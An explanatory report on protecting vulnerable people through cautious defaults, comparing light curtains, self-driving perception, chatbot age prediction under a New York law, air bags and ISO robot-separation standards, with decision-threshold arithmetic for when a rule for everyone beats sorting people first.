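# Protecting people without first identifying them: cautious defaults in robots, self-driving vehicles and chatbots

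## What it means to protect people without identifying them

Some of the people who encounter robots, self-driving vehicles and chatbots are more easily harmed than others. A knock that bruises a factory worker may break an eighty-year-old's bone, and a conversation that doesn't trouble an adult may harm a thirteen-year-old. Designers can protect more vulnerable people in two ways. One is to build a machine that recognises a child or a frail adult and then slows down or limits what it does. The other is to make the machine's ordinary behaviour safe enough for them that it doesn't need to recognise them. Factories have used the second approach around dangerous machinery for decades. Road vehicles and chatbots now use parts of it, usually combined with the first.

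A robot arm in a factory often works inside a cell with a light curtain across the opening. *Safety light curtain theory of operation* explains that a transmitter sends a row of parallel infrared beams to a receiver, and when any opaque object interrupts a beam, the controller sends the machine a stop signal. The arm stops whether the object is a maintenance worker, a child on a factory visit or a toppling cardboard box.

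The self-driving company Aurora (2021) published a video in which a box falls out of a pickup truck ahead of one of its vehicles. The perception software, which turns sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions, had no category that fit the box, so it tagged it as a generic object. It then passed the box's current and predicted positions to the planning software, which stopped the vehicle.

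The chatbot case comes from a New York law, S9051B, that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists a dozen "unsafe" features, including sexually explicit output, suggestions that the chatbot is human, and encouragement to keep the conversations secret. An operator may provide these features only after determining that the user is not a minor, so a chatbot that complies will withhold sexually explicit role-play from a new user until the operator has evidence that the user is an adult.

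### Three levels of recognition

These protections use different amounts of information. At the lowest level, *presence detection*, a machine registers only that something is there. At the next level it registers that the thing is a person, and at the highest that the person is of a certain kind, such as a child or a user under 18. For anything above presence detection, the machine must conclude what or who is in front of it. That conclusion is its *label*, such as "bicycle", "adult" or "under 18".

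The light curtain detects only that something is present, because a hand and a broom handle interrupt a beam in the same way. Braking for the fallen box also requires only presence detection. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a short formal argument for why. Let each obstacle *i* occupy a region *O*ᵢ of the ground. A vehicle avoids every obstacle if it stays outside every *O*ᵢ, which is the same as staying outside their union, *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂ ∪ … ∪ *O*ₘ. The union is the occupied part of the ground, and a planner can steer clear of it without a record of which part is a cyclist and which is a rubbish skip.

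The argument covers only avoidance. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that classification still helps with predicting movement and planning manoeuvres, which matters because the regions move. A cyclist and a skip may occupy similar patches of road now but very different ones in two seconds.

Neither of these cases uses the middle level, though a factory owner might want it. Where pallets pass through the curtain all day, an arm that stopped for people but not for pallets would save a good deal of time. Factories often use a cruder method, which *Know the benefits and limitations of light curtains, mats, new technologies* calls "muting". The controller switches the curtain off during a part of the cycle that the engineers consider harmless, such as when a pallet enters or leaves. The curtain protects nobody during that time, so a person who walks in beside the pallet is safe only if the engineers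 were right about that part of the cycle and the controller has timed it correctly.

A chatbot reaches the lower two levels with almost no effort, because the messages it receives nearly always come from a person. The New York rule depends on the highest level, and no sensor measures age. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, relies on *age prediction*, an estimate from account data and behaviour. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals that include the general topics a user talks about, the times of day the account is active and the account's age. *Age verification* is the stronger alternative, in which the user supplies outside proof such as an identity document or a live selfie.

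The same chatbot can have protections at different levels, though. OpenAI has been considering an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content for adults. After repeated delays it has no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), so the existing restrictions on erotica still apply to users of all ages. Restricting erotica for everyone doesn't require knowing anyone's age. Allowing it for adults would move this protection up to the highest level, and protecting teenagers would then depend on the age check.

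### Three designs

The light curtain is a *rule for everyone*, a protection that applies to all people without sorting them. Legislators sometimes offer such a rule as an alternative to sorting. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) summarizes California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 as requiring a business either to estimate its users' ages or to give every user the protections meant for children.

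A system with a *fallback default* tries to label each person and treats them according to the label. It applies the protection when it has no label or the label is uncertain. ChatGPT, for example, moves an account into ChatGPT for Teens if its age-prediction model places the user under 18. That version limits sexual, romantic or violent role-play, among other things. For uncertain cases, OpenAI writes in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that "we default to a safer experience".

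A default that applies only when the model doubts the user's age doesn't protect a teenager whom the model confidently mistakes for an adult. For example, a 15-year-old might use an account that a parent opened years ago. If the family shares the login and most of the questions are about tax and car repairs, the model may be highly confident that the user is an adult and give the teenager the adult version. Lowering the threshold for doubt would catch more such users, but it would also give more adults the teen version. It would still miss any teenager whose account looks adult enough.

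With *release on evidence*, everyone starts out protected, and the operator lifts the protection from a person only on evidence that they do not need it. The New York law works this way. Until the state's detailed rules on age checks are in force, an operator may rely on a user's statement that they are a minor, but not on a statement that they are an adult, so typing "I am 34" does not remove the protection. Computer security has long followed the same principle by denying users access to a file until somebody grants it.

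Lifting a default protection on evidence that a user is an adult still depends on classifying that user correctly. If a selfie check estimates a 16-year-old's age as 19, the 16-year-old loses the protection. The act defines a "covered minor" as a user whom the operator actually knows to be a minor, so an operator that ran a permitted check and got a wrong answer would appear to have complied, despite leaving the 16-year-old unprotected.

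Real products combine these designs. ChatGPT adds a release step to its fallback default. An adult whom the model has placed in the teen version can verify their age through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, and OpenAI then removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on that account. This is convenient for the adult, but no later prediction will catch a mistake by Persona. The verification step also does not check people whom the model has confidently classified as adults.

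### Replacing the label

If a person who needs a protection would lose it when their true label is replaced with a wrong one, the design depends on identifying them. Testing a running system properly involves more than this, but this check is enough to sort most cases.

| Design | Label missing or unsure | Label confidently wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule for everyone | Protected | Protected |
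| Fallback default | Protected | Not protected |
| Release on evidence | Protected | Protected, unless the wrong label came from evidence that the operator accepts |

Only the rule that covers everyone produces the same result in every case, because it doesn't depend on labels. The robot arm stops when a worker crosses the light curtain, even if the worker has been labelled a pallet or a shadow.

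The vehicle is harder to classify. If the software tags a pedestrian as a generic object, the vehicle should still stop, just as it did for the box. But a vehicle that brakes hard for every object is also dangerous, particularly if it is an 80,000-pound truck at motorway speed. Aurora's *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (2026) describes how the company handles this in its trucks. A software layer called the Remainder Explainer determines whether sensor returns that the main system could not classify come from a physical obstacle. It then gives the obstacle a machine-learned "avoidance score" based on its size, estimated material and motion. A cinder block counts as a hazard, while a tumbleweed counts as "soft", so the truck may run over it if traffic leaves no room to change lanes.

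The truck can therefore avoid an object without identifying it, but whether it must do so depends on whether the object is labelled "soft". In a hypothetical case, such a system might score a person lying under a blanket as soft debris. That person would lose protection because of a wrong label, even though the system had never tried to tell people from objects. I would call this a rule to avoid everything, with an exception for soft objects, and the exception is what needs checking.

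This amounts to a rule for everyone with a release attached, and the release is the part that needs checking.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A *miss* is treating a member of the protected group as someone who needs no protection, as when a 15-year-old gets the adult version of a chatbot. A *false alarm* is applying the protection to someone or something that does not need it, as when an adult is placed in ChatGPT for Teens or, in an example from Aurora, a vehicle stops suddenly because its software mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle. Research papers do not always use these terms. Stewart and colleagues asked language models whether a speaker was over 13, so they call a child whom a model classified as over 13 a "false positive", which is a miss in the terms used here.

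Protecting everyone by default prevents a system from failing to protect someone because it mislabeled them, but it also causes false alarms, such as a robot arm stopping for a box. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many people need the protection and how serious each kind of error is.

A sensor can fail or an age check can time out, leaving the system without an answer. A *fail-safe* system then applies the protection, while a *fail-open* system withholds it. The light curtain is fail-safe. It stops the machine when the transmitter and receiver become misaligned, when the light emission stops, or when any other abnormality occurs, according to the manufacturer IDEC's guide *What is a safety light curtain?* An age check that crashes and lets the user through as an adult is fail-open.

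The safe response to a missing answer also varies with the setting. A robot arm can usually just stop, but Aurora points out that a truck that loses a sensor on a motorway has to keep perceiving the road until it reaches a shoulder. Fail-safe behaviour deals only with missing answers, so even a fully fail-safe system can remove a child's protections because of a wrong answer.

### The design person

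When engineers set a limit meant to hold for all people, they assume a body, a speed and a way of behaving. This assumed person, the *design person*, is a choice and may not represent everyone.

The spacing of a light curtain's beams depends on what it is meant to detect. Curtains that guard the perimeter of a work area have widely spaced beams because they need to detect a whole body. OSHA's *Presence Sensing Devices*, guidance from the US workplace safety regulator, warns against using them at the point where a press closes, where the device has to protect fingers and hands. A hand may pass undetected between beams that a torso would block. The curtain hasn't mislabelled anything in that case, so replacing labels would not reveal the problem.

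The equivalent for vehicles is the smallest obstacle that the designers undertake to detect. In a simplified example from Bansal and colleagues, a laser scanner reliably detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever *y* ≥ *ax* + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the scanner. If a safety standard sets the minimum height at 10 cm, detection is guaranteed only out to a distance of (0.10 − *b*)/*a* metres, and the vehicle must drive slowly enough to stop within it. The guarantee doesn't cover anything lower than 10 cm, such as a hand lying flat on the road.

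Posture can matter as much as size. According to a 2025 recall report published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a stopped or barely moving Zoox robotaxi could, in certain rare situations, lose track of a person lying on the ground right beside it and set off again. The defect depended on the person lying in particular spots next to the vehicle, not on who they were. Zoox had updated the software on all its vehicles in public use by 21 May 2025.

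For a chatbot, the design person is defined mostly by age. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* uses a 15-year-old as its example of a user whom ChatGPT should answer differently from an adult, and the company intends ChatGPT for people aged 13 and up. A nine-year-old who uses it anyway may well be correctly labelled "under 18", but would then get protections that OpenAI designed for teenagers.

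## Choosing between one rule for everyone and sorting people first

Five quantities are enough for a rough comparison between a rule for everyone and a sorter, meaning a system that labels people first and protects only some of them:

- *p* is the share of people who belong to the protected group, among those the system actually meets.
- *H* is the harm of leaving one of them unprotected.
- *C* is the cost of restricting someone who needs no protection.
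- *m* is the miss rate, the share of the protected group that the sorter treats as needing no protection.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of everyone else that the sorter restricts.

A rule for everyone misses nobody but restricts all the people who don't need it, so its average cost per person is (1 − *p*)*C*. Sorting costs *pmH* for the misses plus (1 − *p*)*fC* for the false alarms. The rule for everyone is therefore cheaper when

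*pmH* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C*.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are under 18 (*p* = 0.10), and a sorter has *m* = 0.12 and *f* = 0.05. The sorter misses 12 teenagers and restricts 45 adults, while the rule for everyone misses no teenagers and restricts all 900 adults. Switching from sorting to the rule protects 12 more teenagers but restricts 855 more adults, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than about 71 false alarms (855/12).

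*H* is easy to overstate because it must be averaged over all unprotected teenagers, most of whom come to no harm. If one in a thousand suffers a grave injury and the rest suffer nothing, *H* is a thousandth of that injury, and a break-even of 71 means that the injury must be 71,000 times as bad as restricting one adult. Using the full injury for *H* would treat the risk as a certainty. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn of a related mistake in medicine. When doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, such as a recurring blood clot, they can count that outcome in both the probability and the harm.

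The restriction may also have drawbacks for the teenager, which should be subtracted from *H*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. The cost table for a well-known loan dataset charged a bank 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal. The two entries had been measured from different starting points.

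### Which input matters most

This table shows how the break-even ratio *H*/*C* moves from 71 when one input changes and the others stay fixed. A higher ratio makes a rule for everyone harder to justify.

| Input | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected share, *p* = 0.10 | 150 | 32 |
| Miss rate, *m* = 0.12 | 143 | 36 |
| False-alarm rate, *f* = 0.05 | 73 | 68 |

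The share of users who need protection matters most, followed closely by the share of those users that sorting misses. A rule for everyone that makes sense in a school, where most users are children, may therefore make little sense in an accountancy firm that uses the same software. The rate at which sorting wrongly flags adults hardly matters while it is small, because a rule for everyone restricts nearly all of those adults too, along with many more.

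Because *f* has little influence, a designer can also often improve the sorter by accepting more false alarms. Suppose that a lower threshold for restricting people cuts the miss rate to 2% and raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. The sorter now misses two teenagers and restricts 270 adults, and the break-even rises to 315. At *H* = 100*C*, the total loss per thousand users is 1,245*C* with the original sorter, 900*C* with the rule for everyone and 470*C* with the retuned sorter. Comparing the rule for everyone with a badly tuned sorter therefore makes the rule look better than it is.

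Research on public aid has reached a similar result about tuning. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, modelled an agency that can screen only a limited share of the population for people in serious need. They compared a small increase in the number screened with a small improvement in the prediction. When the prediction explained between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency could screen no more people than the number in need, screening more people helped at least as much as improving the prediction. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. However, the model assumes that screening someone who isn't in need does no harm, so only the budget limits how many people the agency screens.

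Sorting people first looks better when each intervention uses up something scarce. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) compared ways of sending canvassers to tenants at risk of eviction in and around St. Louis. For the same travel cost, visiting high-risk properties prevented more expected evictions than canvassing whole neighbourhoods. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, found that choosing whole groups, such as districts, beats choosing individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive and individual need is hard to predict. These aid results apply more directly to human review than to content filters, which can run for every user at almost no extra expense.

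The miss rate is also hard to measure, because a tester needs people whose true group is known. Estimating a 12% miss rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 1,000 members of the protected group. Finding that many means checking about 10,000 people if the group makes up a tenth of users, or about 100,000 if it makes up a hundredth. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (2026) simulated a similar problem for medical referrals. With an event rate of 2%, certifying the decisions for people who might need a referral typically took between 42,268 and 65,874 patients. A test that averaged over the whole population could stop after as few as 500, because the low-risk majority is easy to classify. Good overall accuracy may therefore be weak evidence about *m*.

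### The threshold for one person

The same costs give a rule for a single person. Let *q* be the probability that this person belongs to the protected group, given everything the system knows. Leaving them unprotected costs *qH* on average and restricting them costs (1 − *q*)*C*. Protection is the better choice when *qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which rearranges to

*q* > *C*/(*C* + *H*).

If failing to protect a minor is 71 times as bad as protecting an adult unnecessarily, the system should protect any user whose chance of being a minor is above 1/72, or about 1.4%. That includes a user who is 95% likely to be an adult, who still has a 5% chance of being a minor.

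This rule appeared first in medicine, where Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975 as the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. Djulbegovic and colleagues give their formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one. It is the same formula with different letters. Elkan derived it for classifiers and pointed out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan also showed that a decision between two actions depends on only one number, which is the ratio *H*/*C* in this report's notation, so nobody has to express either quantity in money.

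The group calculation and the one-person rule give the same result. In the chatbot example, the sorter labels 867 people "adult", and 12 of them are teenagers. Someone with that label therefore has a 1.4% chance of being under 18, which equals the one-person rule's threshold at the break-even ratio. Above that ratio, even people labeled "adult" are too likely to be teenagers to go unprotected.

### When a label has no value

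Before the sorter runs, each user has a 10% chance of being under 18. The label "under 18" raises this to 66%, and "adult" lowers it to 1.4%. The labels are useful only if the threshold falls between 1.4% and 66%.

If *H* = 20*C*, the threshold is 4.8% and the two labels lead to different actions. Sorting results in a loss of 285*C* per thousand users, compared with 900*C* under one rule for everyone. If *H* = 100*C*, the threshold is 1.0% and the right action is to protect users under either label. Following the "adult" label would then result in a loss 345*C* higher per thousand users than ignoring it.

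Decision theorists call the saving from a piece of information its *value of information*. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the largest reduction in expected loss that a signal allows, compared with the best single action taken without it. The label is worth 615*C* per thousand users at *H* = 20*C* and nothing at *H* = 100*C*. Its value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can ignore it. But collecting a label can cost money and reduce privacy, so a label with no value isn't worth collecting.

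*Revelation Control* (2026) states that information can predict something and still be useless for choosing among the available actions, so even an accurate label may have no value. This matters to designers because adding a new action can make an old label useful. For example, a label that never changes whether a chatbot withholds something might still help it choose between two ways of explaining the refusal.

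The same reasoning applies to malaria treatment. In *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (2013), Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues calculated when a clinic in rural Burkina Faso should test a feverish patient before treating. In the rainy season, malaria caused 63.1% of fevers in children under five. When they counted only deaths, testing these children was worthwhile only if that probability was below 3.2%. Above that cutoff, malaria would still be likely enough after a negative result to justify treatment, so the nurse should treat every feverish child without testing. The World Health Organization recommended testing first at the time. In the dry season, the probability was 3.2% and the cutoff 3.1%, so a slightly better test could have reversed the advice.

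A fallback default relies on a classifier that can decline to answer, as some can. The standard rule for when to decline dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In the two-class version given in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier abstains when the probability of a class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for abstaining and the penalty for an error is 1. With *c* = 0.2, it would call a user an adult whenever the chance of their being under 18 was below 20%. This rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If mistaking a minor for an adult is 71 times worse than the reverse, a user with a 19% chance of being under 18 is far above the 1.4% threshold and should keep the protection.

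A fallback default also gives "unsure" and "under 18" the same protection, so the boundary between them has no effect. Only the boundary between "unsure" and "adult" matters, and it should be at *C*/(*C* + *H*). Designers who set it by how confident the model seems ignore *C* and *H*.

This assumes that the model's probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and that the costs are usually unknown too. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gaps between groups. In the chatbot example, the 12% miss rate could be the average of a 5% chance of a miss for 90 teenagers and a 75% chance for the other ten.

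### Five conditions for dropping the label

Hospitals have replaced a label for known carriers of blood-borne infections with a rule for all patients. In 1987, CDC's *Recommendations for Prevention of HIV Transmission in Health-Care Settings* told staff to treat every patient's blood as potentially infectious, because medical history and examination could not reliably identify everyone with HIV. Wearing gloves for every blood draw made the separate isolation category for known carriers unnecessary. The agency kept other isolation precautions for conditions such as tuberculosis, which gloves don't stop. Whether one rule can replace sorting therefore depends on the hazard.

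Five conditions need to hold. The arithmetic above quietly assumes most of them.

*One action is safe for every group.* Early air bags did not meet this condition. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) estimates that air bags had saved 5,303 front-seat occupants by March 2000, 72% of them unbelted. By April, investigators had also confirmed that the bags had killed 158 people, including 92 children. An unbelted adult in a fast crash needs a bag that inflates with great force, while a child right beside the dashboard in a slow crash needs one that inflates gently or not at all. On the passenger side, the bags had saved 807 people and killed 98. Air bags still saved more people than they killed, but the harm from treating everyone the same now included children's deaths.

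The victims were all very close to the air bag when it began to inflate, whatever their age or size. The regulator's 2000 rule let manufacturers protect young children in any of three ways: switch the bag off when a sensor detects a child, switch it off when the child is too close, or make it inflate gently enough to be low-risk. Only the first requires the car to recognise a child. By 2012 there were no confirmed child air-bag deaths in vehicles from model year 2004 or later, according to OHS Online's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule*. Parents probably helped by moving children to the back seat. Fatal-crash data for cars with passenger air bags show that the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back had already risen from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

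*The system can sense the hazard without the label.* A sensor can measure how close a person is to an air bag, but a nurse can't see malaria parasites in a feverish patient. Bisoffi and colleagues put the probability of malaria at 25.1% for patients aged five and over in the rainy season. When they counted only deaths, testing was worthwhile if that probability was between 3% and 60.9%. The nurse can find the hazard only by finding out whether the label "has malaria" applies, and the answer changes what the nurse should do.

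A rule for everyone works only if the system can act in time. If an industrial mixer's blades take ten seconds to stop, a sensor that detects any arm reaching in will trigger too late to keep the arm from moving blades. The remedy is a rule for everyone that applies earlier, such as a lid that stays locked until the blades are still. Sorting people also takes time, which often favours a default. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) modelled an agency that could delay its aid to predict need better. When need was very unequal or the budget large, the loss from delay could outweigh the gain from better prediction.

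*People can tolerate the precaution.* *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical group of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test, 10% of whom have a dangerous cancer. Doing a biopsy on all of them would find every dangerous cancer, but nine in ten men would have an unnecessary procedure that is painful and can cause sepsis. For a doctor who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, using a prediction model was equivalent to avoiding about 40 biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. Doing a biopsy on everyone was better than using the model only for doctors who would do a biopsy at a cancer risk below 2 or 3%, which means considering a missed cancer at least 32 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

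A designer can sometimes lower *C*. For example, OpenAI offers a selfie check to wrongly restricted adults, so those who use it are restricted only briefly.

*People can't easily escape it.* Seat belts are a protection for everyone, and according to NHTSA they cut the risk of death for front-seat car occupants by 45% when worn properly. But only 66.9% of people wore them in 1997, and more than two thirds of those who died in frontal crashes were unbelted. Gloves also work only when worn. A survey that CDC cites found one dentist with HIV among 1,231 dentists and hygienists. That dentist did not routinely wear gloves, although the survey can't show that this caused the infection.

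Even a little evasion can sharply raise the break-even ratio. Suppose a strict rule drives a share *e* of the protected group to get around it, while nobody evades the sorted version. Evasion adds *peH* to the harm under the strict rule, and the break-even ratio becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)/(*p*(*m* − *e*)). If 6% of the teenagers in the chatbot example evade the rule, the ratio doubles from 71 to about 143. If 12% do, the rule protects no more teenagers than sorting does, so it isn't the better choice at any ratio.

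### Whether harm and cost fit on one scale

All of this requires somebody to say how many adults facing restrictions would be as bad as one teenager being injured. Many people would refuse on principle. They may think that no amount of inconvenience is as bad as a serious injury, or that nobody is entitled to trade one person's safety for another's convenience.

The malaria study shows how much can depend on the answer. If only deaths count, patients aged five and over should be treated when their probability of malaria is above 7.1%. When Bisoffi and colleagues included the €2 price of the drugs and valued a life saved at €3,150, the threshold rose to 52.5%. At their lower value of €525, treatment wasn't worth its cost even for a patient who certainly had malaria.

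One reply is that people make such comparisons all the time. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes doctors who treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability but want near-certainty before starting chemotherapy. Vickers and colleagues suggest getting the ratio by asking how many unnecessary biopsies a doctor would do to find one cancer. A designer can ask how many adults it would be acceptable to restrict to protect one more teenager. The answer needn't be precise. If the break-even is 71 and everyone consulted gives a number between 200 and 5,000, they can still agree on the rule.

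I think this reply works better in medicine than for chatbots or vehicles, because the patient who risks the unnecessary biopsy is also the one who might have the cancer. A protective default restricts adults for the benefit of teenagers, so each group's answer will be predictable if we ask how much restriction on adults it would accept for a given gain in teenagers' safety.

Designers can also avoid exchange rates by comparing only the worst outcomes. If the worst result of leaving people unprotected is a death and the worst result of restricting them is annoyance, the designer protects everyone. The designer has to rank the outcomes but doesn't need a ratio between them or an estimate of *p* or *m*. NHTSA reasoned partly this way in 2000. It was unsure whether manufacturers could improve protection for unbelted adults while reducing the danger to children and small women, so it chose the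 lower of two proposed speeds for the unbelted crash test. It described this approach as involving "the least uncertainty for the occupants who have been most at risk".

The weakness of this reply is that it ignores probability, so it would justify restricting every user to protect one in ten million. It also gives no clear answer when both choices can kill. A vehicle that brakes for a harmless shadow may be hit from behind, and a chatbot that won't discuss drug doses may fail an adult caring for someone after an overdose. Comparing regret, meaning how far each choice falls short of the best one available, avoids some of these problems. But measuring regret again requires a common scale. Jacobsen and Kohli prove worst-case limits on regret, and they begin by giving each person a welfare score between 0 and 1.

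The air-bag decision had the same difficulty, because an unbelted adult could also die in a fast crash. NHTSA accepted the lower test speed partly because it judged that existing bags already protected such adults well, and it made the speed provisional while it collected more data. The cautious choice still depended on estimating how much protection unbelted adults would lose.

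## Robots that slow or stop before anyone is within reach

Light curtains suit machines that people approach through a known opening, but many robot arms stand on an open factory floor, where workers walk past or step up to load parts. Factories protect people near these arms with *speed and separation monitoring*. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest object, and the controller slows the arm as the object approaches, then stops the arm before the two can touch.

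*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes two working factory cells where robots slow or stop before anyone is within reach. A laser scanner monitors the floor around each robot, which engineers have divided into an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty. An object in the warning field at distance *d* limits the arm to a fraction (*d* − *d*₀)/(*d*₁ − *d*₀) of full speed, where *d*₀ and *d*₁ are the distances to the field's inner and outer boundaries. With boundaries at 1.2 m and 2.2 m, a person standing 1.7 m away limits the arm to half speed. The arm stops when an object reaches the inner boundary, and the controller keeps checking that the arm stays still.

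*Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation* explains that slowing a robot arm before stopping it helps because a fast arm, especially a large one, takes longer to stop. An arm that has already slowed needs less room to stop, so people who are only passing by may slow it without stopping it.

A stopped robot also needs safeguards against restarting while someone is still inside the guarded space. A scanner that covers the whole floor can confirm that the space is empty, but a light curtain detects a worker only while they are crossing it. The current edition of ISO 13855, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for placing safeguards, is *Safety of machinery* (2024). It requires further measures against a restart wherever a whole person can fit inside the guarded space. Unless another sensor detects people there, the restart button must be out of reach from inside.

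Like a light curtain, these steps work without identifying what has been detected. A laser scanner sends out light and measures what comes back, so it registers both a trouser leg and a pallet as objects. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021) complain in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* that existing sensors waste time by treating a driverless cart like a worker. ISO 13855 defines a sensor's detection zone as the zone in which it must detect a test piece, an object with specified properties.

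### The protective distance

The inner boundary has to be far enough away that the arm is still before anyone gets to it. Himmelsbach and colleagues set out the usual calculation, which comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share space with people. It adds up everything that can close the gap:

*D* = *w*(*r* + *s*) + *vr* + *b* + *a*

Here *w* is the person's speed, *r* is the system's reaction time, and *s* is the time the arm takes to stop once it starts braking. The arm moves at speed *v* during the reaction time and then travels a distance *b* while braking. The last term, *a*, combines an allowance for intrusion (how far a hand or other body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor registers it) with allowances for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

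Suppose the system reacts in 0.1 s and the arm, moving at 1 m/s, then takes 0.3 s and 0.15 m to stop. The allowances come to 0.3 m.

| Part of the distance | Person walking at 1.6 m/s | Person running at 3 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person's travel in 0.4 s | 0.64 m | 1.20 m |
| Robot's travel during reaction | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
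| Protective distance | 1.19 m | 1.75 m |

A runner who enters a 1.19 m zone reaches the arm before it stops. If the arm is moving straight towards the runner and brakes evenly, they meet after about 0.32 s, with the arm still travelling at 0.28 m/s. These figures assume perfect measurements and no undetected intrusion. If measurement errors and undetected intrusion use up the whole allowance for them, the runner and the arm meet after 0.23 s, with the arm travelling at 0.57 m/s.

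The scanner has worked correctly in both cases. The failure comes from the *design person*, whom the engineers assumed to be walking.

An engineer who expects people to run can extend the zone to 1.75 m, which increases its area from 4.4 to 9.6 square metres if people can approach from all sides. The engineer can instead keep the 1.19 m zone and run the arm more slowly. With the same braking force, about 0.55 m/s would be slow enough, because stopping time and distance both shrink with speed. Either change protects everyone who runs, without a sensor that can recognise running.

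### Whose speed and whose reach

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a safety equipment maker, explains that the standard also has a higher speed of 2 m/s for hands and arms. Designers use the higher speed for short distances. If that speed gives a distance above half a metre, they may recalculate with the walking speed, but the final distance must be at least half a metre.

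ISO describes these speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience". But the standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, and it covers only people aged 14 and over. A zone sized for walking can therefore meet the standard's distance rules and still not protect someone who runs or trips towards the arm.

A companion standard, ISO 13857 (*Safety of machinery*, 2019), sets how far a hazard must be from a fence so that people can't reach it with a hand or foot. A hazard 1 m above the floor that is unlikely to cause injury, and could cause only a minor one, must be at least 1 m behind a fence 1.2 m high, or 0.3 m behind one 1.6 m high. These distances assume the person wears ordinary shoes, doesn't climb or jump, and has no chair to stand on or rod to reach with.

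Who is hardest to protect depends on the safeguard. With a fence, it is a tall person with long arms who can reach over it, and with a gap, it may be a small child whose arm fits where an adult's does not. ISO 13857 generally covers people aged 14 and over, and the shortest 5% of 14-year-olds are up to about 1.4 m tall. The standard also provides figures for children over three reaching through openings with their arms, but it has no data on children's legs.

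ISO says that covering everyone isn't practical. The distances are meant to cover 95% of the population, so "some people of extreme dimensions" will still be able to reach the hazard. People with special needs may require additional measures if their bodies differ from the assumed dimensions. Applying the same distance to everyone therefore doesn't protect everyone equally well.

An employer can make some of the assumptions true by admitting only adults, training them and forbidding running near the robots. A designer who uses the same approach speed of 1.6 m/s for a robot in a shop or a school has to check whether it is still suitable.

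### How ISO 10218 took in the method

Until 2025, companies that installed robots near people had to consult two documents. The main robot safety standard, ISO 10218, listed speed and separation monitoring as an option but gave little detail, and ISO/TS 15066 supplied the formulas. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 combines the two documents.

ISO's *Robotics* has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine. Part 2 (2025) covers the finished installation, including the workpieces and the program for the task. Most of ISO/TS 15066 went into Part 2, and *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) traces where each piece ended up. Speed and separation monitoring now has its own clause, 5.14.5, and the distance formulas are in Annex L. That annex is normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it.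 The clause after 5.14.5 covers power and force limiting, which allows contact within set limits.

ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be shown to be safe around people. For example, under the distance formula, two factories using the same arm can need different protective distances because one has a slower scanner or gives the arm a heavier load that takes longer to stop.

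Part 2 of ISO 10218 appeared in February 2025, three months after the new edition of ISO 13855, but it cites the 2010 edition of that standard and specifies that only the cited edition applies. Both editions use a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, so the worked example doesn't change.

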